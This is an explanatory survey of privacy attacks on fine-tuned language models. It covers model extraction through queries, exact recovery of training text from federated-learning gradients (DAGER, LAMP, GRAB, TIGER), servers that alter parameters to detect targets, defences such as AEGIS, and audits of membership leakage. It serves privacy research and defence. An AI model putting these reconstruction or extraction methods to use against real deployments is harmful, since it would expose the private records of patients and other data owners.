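An attacker who samples continuations from a model such as GPT-2 must still pick out the real one. Using gradients greatly improved this step in a test by Wang and colleagues on the original training data of Pythia-1.4B, without fine-tuning. They took 2,000 training texts of 100 tokens, used the model to generate 20 alternative second halves for each, and tested how well different classifiers could identify the real text among the 21 versions.

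Random guessing would succeed 4.8% of the time. Among the ordinary membership classifiers, trained on the gradient norms of members and non-members, logistic regression succeeded 15.2% of the time and the neural network 22.1%. The researchers then trained the same kinds of classifier to distinguish training texts from texts with the same opening and a generated ending. Logistic regression then succeeded 90.1% of the time and the neural network 88.3%.

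A good membership test can rank generated candidates poorly because it was trained to separate the model's training texts from new texts written by people, which are somewhat harder for the model to predict. The model's own continuations are sampled from its predictions, so they tend to be easy for it to predict and to have small gradients. Suppose the average gradient norm is 4 for members, 5 for new human texts and 3 for generated texts. A classifier trained on the first two groups learns that a smaller norm indicates membership, so it ranks the generated texts above the real training text.

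The fine-tuned models in the same study did not have this problem, because FLoRa ranks continuations by the ratio of fine-tuned to base loss. Invented but fluent text tends to have low loss under both models, so its ratio stays close to 1, while a memorised record has a much lower loss under the fine-tuned model than under the base model.

The 90% figure probably overstates what gradients would achieve in a real extraction. The researchers added the real continuation to the candidates, although Pythia would rarely have generated it. An attacker can pick out only real continuations that the model generates. These are strongly memorised, and their gradients may look more like those of generated text. The new classifiers may also have learned to tell human writing from machine writing, in which case they would choose the real ending even of a text the model never trained on. The comparison included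 neither such texts nor a classifier trained the same way on token probabilities, so it does not show that ranking the candidates requires the weights.

### Copying a BERT model through queries

Someone without the weights can try to build a substitute. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, sent Wikipedia sentences and random strings of words to a fine-tuned BERT model, then fine-tuned the public BERT on its answers. They had none of the original training data.

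| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Original model | Copy from random words | Copy from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a film review is positive | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| Finding an answer in a passage (F1, a word-overlap score) | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |

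Hiding the probabilities offered little protection. With only the winning label for each Wikipedia query, the copy of the film-review model was 91.3% accurate.

A copy can perform the same task as the original model and still differ from it. On questions built from Wikipedia text, the copied question-answering model's answers matched the original's with an F1 of only 59.2. Krishna and colleagues also trained five models on the original data with different random seeds, and these matched one another on such questions with an F1 of 53.0. The copy was therefore only slightly closer to the original than an independently trained model would be. It had learned the task well but few of the original's peculiarities, where one would expect to find memorised text.

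### Private attributes and the limits of a copy

He, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Extracted BERT Model Leaks More Information than You Think!*, tested whether a copy of a fine-tuned BERT model reveals private information about the original's training data. They fine-tuned BERT on news articles, blog posts or customer reviews and copied each model using queries from a different source. They then computed the copy's hidden states for texts whose private attributes they knew, trained a small network to predict the attributes from them, and applied the network to the original model's training texts.

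For the reviews and blogs, the attributes were the author's gender and age group. *Killing One Bird with Two Stones* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, gives the age groups as under 34 or over 45 for the reviews and under 20 or over 30 for the blogs. For the news articles, the attacker had to infer which of five frequently mentioned people an article named.

One baseline always guessed the most common value, and the other used the hidden states of public BERT. The table compares the better baseline with the attack on a copy made with as many queries as the original had training texts. It reports F1 scores for the news and accuracies for the rest.

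| Training texts | Better baseline | Attack on the copy |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 50.1% | 84.2% |
| Blog posts | 56.0% | 65.7% |
| Customer reviews | 61.9% | 64.0% |

He and colleagues conclude that the copy learns private information from the original's predictions. The gain was large for the news articles and small for the reviews. For the reviews, it disappeared when the original was XLNet, a different kind of Transformer, and the copy was BERT.

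Two of their results suggest another explanation. A copy made with a tenth as many queries was worse at the original's task of sorting news by topic (61.7% accuracy instead of 72.0%), yet the attack on it scored slightly higher, at 86.1%. A defence that distorted the returned probabilities cut the copy's topic accuracy to 48.0%, but the attack still scored 82.1%. If the information came from the original's answers, a copy that had learned much less from them should have leaked less.

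Fine-tuning on any news articles may simply make BERT's hidden states better at representing who an article is about. If so, the attack would work equally well on articles the original model never trained on, but He and colleagues don't report testing this. As in membership inference, the attacker also already has the text of each record, and is inferring something about the record rather than recovering its text.

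An attacker builds a copy from the public BERT, the queries and the original model's answers, so the copy can reveal private information, such as a patient's diagnosis, only if at least one answer depended on it. The last-layer recovery that Wang and colleagues simulated instead obtains some of the original's actual parameters, up to a fixed distortion. A copy has its own parameters, and its gradient on a private note mainly reflects the attacker's queries.

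## Recovering text from gradients shared during fine-tuning

Someone who downloads a hospital's finished model can compute gradients only for text they already have or have guessed. Membership attacks based on gradient norms use these gradients, and at best they suggest whether the model was trained on a given text. In some kinds of joint training, however, an outsider receives gradients that the hospital computed on its private notes. These can contain enough information to reconstruct the notes word for word, even if the model has memorised nothing.

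### Federated learning

Hospitals that want to train a model together often cannot pool their notes. In federated learning, each hospital keeps its notes and a central server coordinates the training:

1. The server sends the current parameters to every hospital.
2. Each hospital computes the gradient of the loss on a batch of its own notes and returns the gradient.
3. The server averages the gradients, updates the parameters and begins the next round.

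In a common variant called FedAvg, each hospital takes several training steps before it sends an update to the server. Most studies assume that whoever runs the server follows this procedure but tries to learn what they can from the gradients. An eavesdropper on the connection could try to do the same.

### Why a gradient can reveal its input

A Transformer's attention layers begin by multiplying each token's vector by matrices of parameters. *DAGER* (2024) describes an attack that uses the gradient of one of these matrices, W. If the tokens in a batch have input vectors z₁, z₂ and so on, then:

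gradient of W = z₁ × g₁ + z₂ × g₂ + ...

The vector g₁ contains the derivative of the loss with respect to each of the layer's outputs for the first token. Each column of the matrix z₁ × g₁ is z₁ multiplied by one entry of g₁. The full gradient sums these matrices over all tokens, so each of its columns is a weighted sum of the input vectors.

Suppose each vector has three numbers and the private text is "takes methadone". The vector for "takes" is (1, 0, 1) and its g is (2, 0, 1). The vector for "methadone" is (0, 1, 1) and its g is (1, 1, 0).

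| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From "takes" | (2, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |
| From "methadone" | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Gradient of W | (2, 1, 3) | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 1) |

The server receives only the last row. The third number in each of its columns is the sum of the first two, so all three columns lie in one plane, which also contains both input vectors. The server knows the vector of every word in the vocabulary, so it can measure how far each one is from the plane. The distance is 0 only for the two words in the text, "takes" and "methadone". It is 1.15 for "insulin" at (1, 1, 0) and 0.58 for "aspirin" at (0, 0, 1).

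If the text also contained "aspirin", the three input vectors would fill the whole three-dimensional space and every word would pass. The test therefore requires fewer tokens in the batch than the layer has dimensions, which is 768 for BERT-base and the smallest GPT-2. It also requires that no g is a weighted sum of the others, since otherwise the columns would span a smaller space than the inputs. When both conditions hold, a wrong word's vector has practically no chance of lying in the space the columns span.

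BERT and GPT-2 add a position vector to each token's embedding before the first layer, so the attacker learns each word's position by testing every token at every position.

### From approximate to exact recovery

Earlier attacks searched for a text whose gradient matched the one the server received. *LAMP* (Balunović, Dimitrov et al., 2022) starts with random vectors and adjusts them until their gradient is close to the real one. This often finds the right words in the wrong order, because "nice weather is" and "weather is nice" can have similar gradients. The attack therefore periodically tries reordering the words, and keeps a new order if it improves a combined score of the gradient match and the loss under GPT-2.

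The researchers measured recovery with ROUGE scores, which rise when more of the real text is recovered and fall when the output is wrong. For single sentences from linguistics books sent through BERT, the scores were 89.6% for words and 51.9% for pairs of adjacent words. After two epochs of fine-tuning, they were still 85.8% and 46.2%.

DAGER replaces most of this search with the exact test. It uses the gradient from the first attention layer to find which tokens occur at each position. To join these tokens into texts, the attacker computes the vectors that each candidate text would feed into the second layer and checks whether they lie in the span of that layer's gradient.

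The second stage is much easier for GPT-2 than for BERT. In GPT-2, the vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the attacker can build a text one token at a time. If a batch has eight texts of 20 tokens and the first stage leaves eight candidates for each position, extending eight partial texts takes 64 tests per position, or about 1,280 in all. In BERT, every vector depends on the whole text, so the attacker has to test complete texts, of which there are 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸. DAGER reduces this number with shortcuts, such as inferring text lengths from end-of-text markers, and stops after 10 million combinations.

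The table gives the ROUGE scores for words from tests in which the DAGER researchers ran both attacks on film reviews of 10 to 27 words.

| Reviews in the batch | GPT-2: LAMP | GPT-2: DAGER | BERT: LAMP | BERT: DAGER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.4% | 100% | 64.7% | 100% |
| 2 | 11.2% | 100% | 46.4% | 98.1% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 99.3% | 35.1% | 66.8% |
| 8 | 6.8% | 100% | 27.3% | 37.1% |
| 32 | not run | 98.0% | not run | not run |
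| 64 | not run | 2.8% | not run | not run |

DAGER took about two minutes to process a batch of eight reviews on GPT-2 and almost two hours on BERT. BERT is partly protected because the search takes so much computation, so a more efficient search could remove that protection.

These results are for classifiers. If a hospital trains BERT to fill in missing words, the model receives a mask token in place of each hidden word, so the test would find the mask token but miss the word. The hidden word still affects the gradient through the layer that predicts it, and Balunović and colleagues consider masked training easier to attack than classification for similar reasons. GPT-2 trained to predict the next token leaked as much as the GPT-2 classifier, except for the last token of each text, which the model never receives as input.

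DAGER does not depend on memorisation. In batches of 32 reviews, it recovered 96.4% of the text from a GPT-2 that had already trained on the reviews for two epochs, compared with 98.0% from the public model. Larger models leak more because their layers have more dimensions. DAGER recovered 44.1% of the words from GPT-2 Large, which has 1,280 dimensions, in batches of 64 reviews, and 99.7% from a Llama model with 4,096 dimensions, even in batches of 128.

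None of these attacks has a reported result for DistilBERT, but its size offers little protection. Balunović and colleagues attacked a version of TinyBERT with DistilBERT's six layers and 768 dimensions. It leaked slightly more than BERT, with a score of 93.9% for words on the linguistics sentences.

### Batch size, local steps, dropout and frozen layers

The total number of tokens limits exact recovery, so the length of the texts matters as much as their number. DAGER perfectly recovered a 512-token passage of a court case from GPT-2's gradients. Two such passages contain 1,024 tokens, more than the smallest GPT-2's 768 dimensions. A hospital training BERT or the smallest GPT-2 would therefore usually exceed the limit with long passages but not with short messages. Beyond the limit, the attacker can discard the gradient's weakest directions and test candidate text against the rest. On batches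 of 128 linguistics sentences, this raised the score for GPT-2 from 0 to 30.3%.

Taking several local steps before sharing an update gives only limited protection against text recovery. In FedAvg, the server can subtract the parameters it sent out from the ones it got back to obtain the sum of all the steps. If the token embeddings don't change, the vectors entering the first layer are the same at every step, so the sum is still built from them. Inputs to later layers do drift as the parameters change. *DAGER* reports a score of 95.4% on GPT-2 after ten passes over 16 reviews in small batches, falling to 84.2% with a learning rate five times higher.

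LoRA imposes a stricter limit because the attacker sees gradients only for the small add-on matrices. The number of tokens must be smaller than the rank (the smaller dimension) of those matrices. With a rank of 256, the attack recovered about 95% of the words from a Llama model. A rank of 16 would prevent this test from exactly recovering any text longer than 15 tokens.

Most earlier attacks ignored dropout and frozen embeddings, which are both common in fine-tuning. Dropout makes each training step random, so the gradient the attacker computes does not match the real one even when the guessed text is correct. BERT and GPT-2 normally apply dropout to the input vectors too, which should disrupt an exact test against the vocabulary.

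Freezing the embedding table, which holds one vector per vocabulary token, removes a direct leak. In a classifier, only the rows for tokens in the batch can have non-zero gradients, so those rows reveal which tokens the batch contains. In language-model training, the non-zero rows identify the tokens less clearly because BERT and GPT-2 also use the table to predict tokens, which gives every row some gradient.

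Feng, Chegne and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training*, built GRAB, an attack that works with dropout on by treating the dropout pattern as another unknown. GRAB starts from a random guess at the pattern, adjusts it together with the text until the gradients match, and then searches systematically for the best order of the recovered words. On single linguistics sentences, with dropout on and BERT's embeddings frozen, GRAB scored 87.7% for words and 64.3% for word pairs. Without estimating the dropout pattern, it scored 76.9% and 49.5%, and the better version of LAMP scored 75.9% and 36.4%.

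Many earlier attacks also assume that the server knows each text's label and length. Given no labels and only the length of the longest text in each batch, GRAB scored 71.0% for words with eight sentences in a batch and 53.8% with 32. In a further test with 128 sentences, it scored 39.7% for words and 13.6% for word pairs.

The scores for large batches probably overstate the leak. Feng and colleagues compared each real sentence with every recovered one and kept the highest score. With 128 short sentences to choose from, one is likely to share words such as "the" and "is" with the real sentence by chance. The researchers don't report how well unrelated sentences would score, so it is hard to say how much of the 39.7% is real recovery.

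Another defence is for clients to send only the largest 1% of gradient values and set the rest to zero. The attacker can see which values are zero and ignore them, and GRAB still scored 85.9% for words on single sentences, while LAMP failed completely. The defence also cut the model's task score from 0.77 to 0.45, where 0 is equivalent to guessing.

### Noisy and rounded gradients

DAGER accepts a word only if its distance from the space is below a tiny threshold, so small errors in the gradient can make it reject the right words. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaces this yes-or-no test with a search. It adjusts an unknown token's vector so that this vector, and the vectors it produces in later layers, lie as close as possible to the spaces that the gradients reveal. It minimizes the sum of the distances over the first 15 layers, so errors in one layer matter less, and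 then picks the nearest word.

For models that read left to right, like GPT-2, the attack recovers one token at a time. For models that read in both directions, like BERT, it has to adjust all the tokens together. If it only minimises the distances, it tends to produce the same text several times, because copies of one correct text fit the space perfectly. TIGER therefore also requires the recovered vectors to cover the whole space. Without this requirement, its word score on batches of four texts fell from 72.2% to 41.4%.

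The researchers tested two newer models on 16-token texts. Gemma-3-4B processes text left to right, while EmbeddingGemma-300M processes it in both directions. The table shows the ROUGE scores for words. The noise level is the standard deviation of the random noise added to each gradient value.

| Noise | Gemma: 1 text | Gemma: 8 texts | EmbeddingGemma: 1 text | EmbeddingGemma: 8 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
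| None | 98.8% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 71.0% |
| 0.00001 | 97.4% | 83.9% | 48.1% | 21.3% |
| 0.0001 | 94.1% | 27.8% | not reported | not reported |
| 0.001 | 71.1% | 19.4% | not reported | not reported |

DAGER scored between 86% and 94% on Gemma without noise and 0 at every level of added noise. It also scored 0 when the client rounded its gradients to 16 bits, whereas TIGER's score on Gemma fell only from 99.1% to 94.5%. Earlier results with DAGER may therefore understate the risk when clients round their gradients, as they often do to save memory and bandwidth.

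Noise is still a better defence than it might appear from the table. Gemma's accuracy on multiple-choice questions hardly changed until the noise exceeded 0.01, ten times the highest level in the attack tests. A client could therefore add more noise than TIGER faced without losing much accuracy, at least on that task. For EmbeddingGemma, the smallest amount of noise reduced TIGER's score on eight texts to 21.3%, close to LAMP's 19.1%.

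TIGER has not been tried on BERT or GPT-2, and it shares DAGER's limit on the number of tokens. It also assumes the server knows how many texts are in the batch and how long each one is. On single texts of 256 tokens with EmbeddingGemma, it scored 64.5% for recovering words but only 26.5% on a measure that also requires the right word order.

### A server that changes the model

An attacker who controls the server can also send out altered parameters so that the gradients reveal more. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of Privacy Leakage in Federated Large Language Models*, use this to test for membership. They assume that clients train only a few layers of the model to reduce communication. The attacker sets the parameters of the first trainable layers so that one neuron responds only to a chosen target.

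If those are two ordinary fully connected layers, the neuron's output for an input vector X is:

output = max(τ − the sum of the absolute differences between X and the target, 0)

The attacker sets τ to a small positive number, such as 0.1. Suppose the target is (0.5, −0.2). If the client's data contains the target, the differences add up to 0 and the output is 0.1. For another vector, (0.4, 0.3), the differences add up to 0.6 and the output is 0. This type of neuron passes back no gradient when its output is 0, so the server checks the gradient of a single parameter. If that gradient is non-zero, the target was in the batch.

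Vu and colleagues prove that this attack has an advantage of 1, meaning that it identifies every member and wrongly flags no one, provided the client adds no noise. The proof holds for any batch size because other texts leave the neuron at zero. A second attack works when the first trainable layer is an attention layer. It sets up two attention heads that give the same output unless the target is present.

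The researchers ran both attacks on BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and OpenAI's GPT models and report substantial leaks. The proof assumes that a text always produces the same vector when it reaches the trainable layers. Dropout in the frozen layers would change that vector each time, so the attacker would need a larger τ and would risk confusing similar texts. Clients could also inspect the parameters they receive, and a layer of almost entirely ones, minus ones and zeros would look suspicious. The attacker still needs a candidate text, but can test it far more reliably than someone with the finished model.

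### Masking the gradients and its cost

*AEGIS* (2026) describes a defence that hides the parts of the gradient that exact attacks read. It starts from the observation that blocking one source is useless if another remains. The client takes three steps:

1. It freezes the attention matrices, so they have no gradient to send.
2. It adds noise to every row of the embedding gradient, so the rows of absent words no longer stand out.
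3. It adds noise to the gradient of the first matrix in each feed-forward block (the part of a layer that follows attention), which would otherwise reveal its inputs in the same way as an attention matrix.

The client uses the same masked gradient for its own training. Across 11 models and six datasets, the attacks' word scores fell from at least 87% to about 0.5%. The models predicted new text at least as well as without the defence, and the extra computation is negligible. However, freezing attention prevents the model from adapting those layers, and good predictions on average do not guarantee that a model will do as well on a specific task, such as assigning diagnosis codes.

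The protection has formal guarantees for the first two steps but only experimental support for the third. The second matrix in each feed-forward block stays trainable, and its gradient is shared unmasked. By the algebra above, that gradient is also built from the matrix's inputs. In GPT-2, an attacker could in principle compute those inputs for each possible opening of a text and test them against the gradient, one token at a time.

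The evidence on simpler noise defences conflicts. *AEGIS* reports that DAGER still works with noise of 0.1, while Kalikman and colleagues found that it fails at 0.00001. The two teams probably tested different versions of the attack. The version in the *AEGIS* experiments also uses the embedding gradient and ranks words by their scores, which is less sensitive to noise than using a fixed threshold.

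Hospitals can also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of their gradients. Feng and colleagues point out that combining several clients' gradients is equivalent to training on one larger batch. If ten hospitals each contributed four passages of 512 tokens, the sum would cover 20,480 tokens, far more than BERT's 768 dimensions, which would prevent exact recovery. However, Vu and colleagues' neuron would still respond if any of the hospitals held the target text.

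## Fine-tuning conditions that change the leak and the gap

Training choices such as the number of epochs can make a model leak more to every attacker. They can also change the gap, which is how much better an attack does with the weights than with the outputs alone. Suppose a loss attack, which uses only the outputs, has an AUC of 0.60, and a gradient attack, which uses the weights, has 0.64. If longer training raises them to 0.85 and 0.86, the model leaks far more, but the gap shrinks from 0.04 to 0.01. A hospital needs to know the leak before it lets outsiders use its model. If it plans to publish the weights, it also needs to know the gap.

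### An audit by the party that fine-tunes

*On Active Privacy Auditing in Supervised Fine-tuning for White-Box Language Models* (Sun, Wu and Zhang, 2024) measures both the leak and the gap on GPT-2 with an audit called PARSING. The auditor is whoever fine-tunes the model, so they have the weights after every epoch and know which texts were in the fine-tuning data. The audit therefore estimates what an exceptionally well-informed attacker could learn.

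The researchers fine-tuned each model for 40 epochs on 10,000 or 20,000 texts, cut off at 128 tokens. The tasks included sorting texts by topic, recognising names and answering questions. The audit has four steps:

1. Run a text through the model and record the outputs of its layers, called forward properties.
2. Compute the loss, the gradients of the last attention block and the gradient norms of all layers, called backward properties.
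3. Compress each group of numbers with a small neural network, and join the results into one vector.
4. Pass the vector to a classifier that predicts membership.

These networks learn from 5,000 members and 5,000 non-members. The training objective rewards correct predictions, pulls the members' vectors together and pushes them away from those of non-members. The printed formulas use cosine similarity, which would have the opposite effect on the vectors, so the code presumably uses a distance.

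The table compares PARSING on GPT-2 XL with the loss attack and with an older white-box attack that uses only the last layer's outputs. Balanced accuracy is the share of correct answers when members and non-members are equally common. Each figure is the highest the attack reached during fine-tuning, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | Balanced accuracy: loss | Balanced accuracy: last layer | Balanced accuracy: PARSING | TPR at 10% FPR: loss | TPR at 10% FPR: last layer | TPR at 10% FPR: PARSING |
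|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed_RCT (medical abstracts) | 0.719 | 0.668 | 0.741 | 25.8% | 33.3% | 37.1% |
| PubMedQA (medical questions) | 0.706 | 0.692 | 0.765 | 27.4% | 36.8% | 40.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 0.704 | 0.643 | 0.723 | 23.5% | 29.8% | 33.3% |
| AG News | 0.687 | 0.652 | 0.700 | 22.1% | 28.2% | 30.2% |
| Sentiment140 (tweets) | 0.662 | 0.619 | 0.683 | 20.1% | 23.8% | 26.2% |

The leak is large. On PubMed_RCT, PARSING's balanced accuracy of 0.741 is an advantage of 48 points, while every attack on single texts in the 2021 clinical-notes study had an advantage below 10. The gap between PARSING and the loss attack is much smaller, since the loss attack has an advantage of 44 points. In balanced accuracy, PARSING leads the loss attack by 1.3 to 2.2 points on four of these tasks and by 5.9 on PubMedQA.

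PARSING's lead is clearer at a false-positive rate of 10%, but that rate is lenient. If one candidate in ten is a member, only 29% of the texts that PARSING flags on PubMed_RCT would be members, compared with 22% for the loss attack. Sun and colleagues show results at lower false-positive rates only as curves.

As in the 2021 study, the white-box attack was trained on labelled examples, while the loss attack used only a threshold. A classifier trained on the model's outputs alone might therefore close part of the gap between them.

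### Gradients against layer outputs

When the two attacks were run separately, the backward attack reached a balanced accuracy of 74.3% on GPT-2 medium and 75.1% on GPT-2 XL, while the forward attack reached 62.7% and 67.8%. However, the forward attack identified more members at low false-positive rates, and the two attacks' AUCs did not differ significantly.

Sun and colleagues suggest that after training, all texts from the same dataset have a low loss and similar gradients, so a classifier that relies on gradients tends to label too many of them as members. A hypothetical attack that flags 90% of members and 40% of non-members has a balanced accuracy of 75%, while one that flags 40% of members and 5% of non-members has a balanced accuracy of 67.5%. But if one candidate in ten is a member, only 20% of the first attack's flags are correct, compared with 47% of the second's. An auditor who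 looked only at balanced accuracy would therefore choose the worse attack for identifying individual patients.

The gradient scores are hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. On GPT-2 medium, gradients alone scored 74.3%, but the full audit, which includes gradients, scored at most 70.1%. Gradients alone also scored higher than the full audit on the large and XL models, and the researchers do not explain why. Depending on which score is right, the lead over the loss attack on PubMed_RCT is 2.8 or 7.0 points for GPT-2 medium and 2.2 or 3.2 points for XL.

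### Model size, epochs and batch size

Averaged over the seven tasks with results for GPT-2 medium, large and XL, the loss attack's balanced accuracy rose from 65.2% on medium to 70.1% on XL, so larger models leaked more. PARSING's lead in balanced accuracy did not grow with model size. It was 2.3 points on medium and 1.7 on both larger models, and its lead at a 10% false-positive rate was about 9 points on all three. On Llama-2 7B, the lead in balanced accuracy fell to between 0.2 and 1.8 points, while the lead at a 10% false-positive rate rose to between 13 and 15 points.

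Ran and colleagues fine-tuned models of different sizes with LoRA on AG News, keeping the number of trained parameters roughly constant. The leak rose with model size up to about a billion parameters, then fell. They suggest that the largest models may generalise better.

Sun and colleagues' audit identified members with 55% accuracy after just one epoch. On GPT-2 medium, the best attack's accuracy rose from 58.4% to 71.7% as the model's accuracy on its task rose from 70.7% to 82.5%. With further training, attack accuracy peaked and then slowly fell, so Sun and colleagues conclude that overtraining does not necessarily increase the risk. However, the fall may come from the audit's classifier, because the model continued to train on the same members. In Ran and colleagues' tests, which stopped at ten epochs, the best AUC kept rising with the difference between training and validation loss,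 and the gap between attacks closed as they all became similarly successful.

Larger batches reduced the leak from GPT-2 medium, perhaps partly because they also reduce the number of training steps. With 20,000 texts, one epoch has 625 steps at a batch size of 32 but only 157 at 128. If the learning rate stays the same, the model trained with larger batches fits its training texts less closely. Sun and colleagues do not separate the effect of batch size from that of the number of steps.

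They also conclude that long texts leak more than short ones. For example, PARSING did better on medical abstracts than on AG News, and on Yelp reviews than on tweets. These datasets also differ in ways other than length, and the 128-token limit cut many long texts short. The gap was similar for long and short texts. PARSING had its largest lead on question answering, 3.9 points on GPT-2 large and 5.9 on GPT-2 XL, but only 1.0 on Llama-2.

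### Overfitting and dropout

Ran and colleagues varied dropout while keeping the model and training texts fixed, which isolates overfitting better than comparing different models does. For Llama-2 on AG News, raising dropout from 5% to 95% reduced the gap between validation and training loss from 0.059 to 0.014 and the best attack AUC from 0.765 to 0.610, while validation loss stayed at 1.098. Weight decay had almost no effect on the leak.

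Average overfitting still doesn't reliably predict attack success. On the chatbot conversations, training and validation loss differed by only 0.007 at 5% dropout, yet the best attack AUC was 0.721. An average can hide memorisation of individual texts, and the training and validation texts may also differ slightly in difficulty.

### Which weights the fine-tuning changes

Training fewer parameters usually reduces the leak. On Llama-2 7B and PubMed_RCT, PARSING's balanced accuracy was 0.766 when all 6.7 billion parameters were trainable, 0.672 with LoRA, which trained 33.6 million, and 0.627 with (IA)³, which trained only 0.6 million scaling factors. Smaller models do not always leak less. GPT-2 medium with all its parameters trainable leaked more (0.701) than Llama-2 13B fine-tuned with LoRA (0.679).

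The location of the trained parameters also matters. In each layer's feed-forward block, an "up" matrix expands each token's vector and a "down" matrix shrinks it back. Ran and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL with LoRA on different sets of matrices, adjusting the rank to keep the number of trained parameters similar. The table gives the best AUC on AG News for attacks with and without the base model.

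| Matrices that LoRA trained | Without the base model | With the base model |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.581 | 0.603 |
| All except down | 0.587 | 0.608 |
| All except up | 0.533 | 0.566 |
| Attention only | 0.536 | 0.572 |
| Up only | 0.595 | 0.626 |
| Down only | 0.530 | 0.559 |

The leak was lower in every run that left LoRA's up matrices frozen. The AUC fell by 0.03 to 0.07, which is more than the standard error of about 0.018. The difference was larger on Pythia, where the AUC was 0.728 when only the up matrices were trained and 0.584 when only the down matrices were. Training only the down matrices raised GPT-2 XL's validation loss from 1.631 to 1.680. The base model added between 0.021 and 0.036 to the AUC whichever matrices LoRA trained. These results do not show the gap between black-box and white-box attacks, because they report only the best score across both.

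Bai and colleagues fine-tuned an image network on 16 photographs per class and tested it with LiRA, the black-box attack that trains reference models. At a false-positive rate of 1%, LiRA identified a median of 98% of members when the whole network was trainable and 51% when only the last layer was. These rates are uncertain because there were so few images, but they suggest that the choice of which weights to train can matter for a small dataset, such as a hospital's. Bai and colleagues nevertheless conclude from their work on image models that this choice hardly affects the strongest attacks.

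### The number of training records

More training records generally weaken black-box attacks, because each record has less influence on the model. Bai and colleagues found a case where the white-box attack did not weaken in the same way. The table gives the median share of members identified at a 1% false-positive rate on the PatchCamelyon tissue images when only the last layer was trainable.

| Images per class | LiRA (black-box) | Inverse Hessian Attack (white-box) |
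|---|---|---|
| 256 | 10% | 3% |
| 1,024 | 7% | 1% |
| 8,192 | 2% | 3% |
| 16,384 | 1% | 5% |
| 65,536 | 1% | 4% |

The white-box attack outperformed LiRA only after LiRA had become almost ineffective. The white-box attack also requires knowing every other training record, so the widening gap between the two reflects that knowledge as well as access to the weights.

Early stopping can hide the effect of training-set size on leakage. Makroo, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Modeling p(x)*, found no consistent relation between the two when they stopped training early, because early stopping limited overfitting on the small sets. When they trained on AG News for 20 epochs instead, models trained on larger sets leaked less.

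### Generating the text or only its label

Makroo and colleagues compared classifiers that learn to generate text with BERT-style classifiers that learn only to predict its label, a comparison that is relevant to the difference between GPT-2 and BERT. They trained Transformers of similar size from scratch on nine public datasets. The generative classifier learns to predict every token of a label followed by the text, such as "Positive: The film was a masterpiece". To classify a new text, it computes the text's probability with each possible label in front and picks the label that gives the highest probability.

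A trained black-box attack that used label probabilities and the true label had an average AUC of 0.81 against the generative classifiers, 0.62 against the BERT-style ones, and 0.56 against classifiers that predict the label as a masked word. According to the researchers, the generative classifiers leak more because they must learn which texts are likely as well as which label fits a text, so they can reveal in two ways that a text was in the training data.

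Raw scores contain more information than probabilities. Suppose a generative classifier gives one text log-scores of −40 for "positive" and −43 for "negative", and another text −60 and −63. Both pairs convert to probabilities of about 95% and 5%. Only the raw scores show that the first text is about 485 million times as likely under the model, and the loss attack uses this kind of evidence.

Someone with the weights can compute scores that a service does not return, which affects the gap between black-box and white-box attacks. Makroo and colleagues trained models with the label at the end of the text. When a model computed only the label's probability, in one pass, the trained attack had an AUC of 0.55. When it scored the whole text with every possible label, the AUC was 0.95. The training was the same in both cases. They studied only black-box attackers, but anyone who downloaded the model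 could run the second kind of scoring, even if the owner's service offered only the first.

The evidence applies only partly to the 2021 study by Jagannatha and colleagues. Makroo and colleagues' models had no pretraining, and most of their attackers saw only label predictions. Jagannatha and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 to predict clinical text and attacked both models using the loss on that text. Their ranking agrees with the newer study's, but a difference in exposed outputs cannot explain the 2021 ranking.

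Few experiments vary one condition while running strong attacks of both kinds, so the effect on the gap is often unknown.

| Condition | Effect on the leak | Effect on the white-box lead |
|---|---|---|
| More epochs | Rises at first; GPT-2 later peaked in the 40-epoch audit | Shrinks when every attack is nearly perfect |
| Larger GPT-2 model | Rises | No clear change |
| Larger batches | Falls | Unknown |
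| Longer texts | Probably rises | Little change |
| Question answering instead of classification | Often rises after long training | Larger on GPT-2, small on Llama-2 |
| More dropout | Falls | Unknown |
| Fewer trainable parameters | Usually falls | Unknown |
| Frozen up matrices | Falls | Unknown |
| More training records | Falls for black-box attacks | Grew on one image dataset, for an attacker who knew all the other records |
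| Generating text instead of only labels | Rises | Can be large if the service returns only label probabilities |
| GPT-2, BERT or DistilBERT in the 2021 study | Highest for GPT-2, lowest for DistilBERT | 1.0 to 1.2 points on all three in the runs with clipped gradients and almost no noise |

### Why DistilBERT leaked least

Jagannatha and colleagues attribute DistilBERT's low leak to its size. DistilBERT was also trained to imitate BERT and may have overfitted the notes less, and their experiments do not separate these explanations.

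Distillation is the least likely cause of DistilBERT's result. DistilBERT learned to imitate BERT on public text before it saw any hospital notes, then trained directly on the notes like the other two models. Distillation could therefore affect the leak only through DistilBERT's starting weights. Sun and colleagues list distillation as a possible defence, but they mean training a small model to imitate one trained on private data, then using the small model in its place. They did not test this, and DistilBERT's result is not evidence that it works.

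Model size has more support as an explanation, since the leak rose with size among the GPT-2 models. But Mireshghallah and colleagues found that the loss attack did only slightly better on the large version of ClinicalBERT than on the base version. The white-box classifiers also had fewer input values from DistilBERT because it has only six layers, but this cannot be the whole explanation because DistilBERT leaked least under the loss attack too.

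Overfitting could explain why model size affects the leak. After fine-tuning, DistilBERT predicted new patients' notes less well than BERT did, so it may have memorised less about its training patients. The 2021 study does not report the training losses needed to check this.

Three experiments would help to separate the explanations:

1. Train a six-layer BERT on public text without imitation, then fine-tune it and DistilBERT on the same notes. If they leak equally, imitation does not matter.
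2. Fine-tune BERT and DistilBERT until the difference between training and test loss is the same for both. If DistilBERT still leaks less, average overfitting is not the whole explanation.
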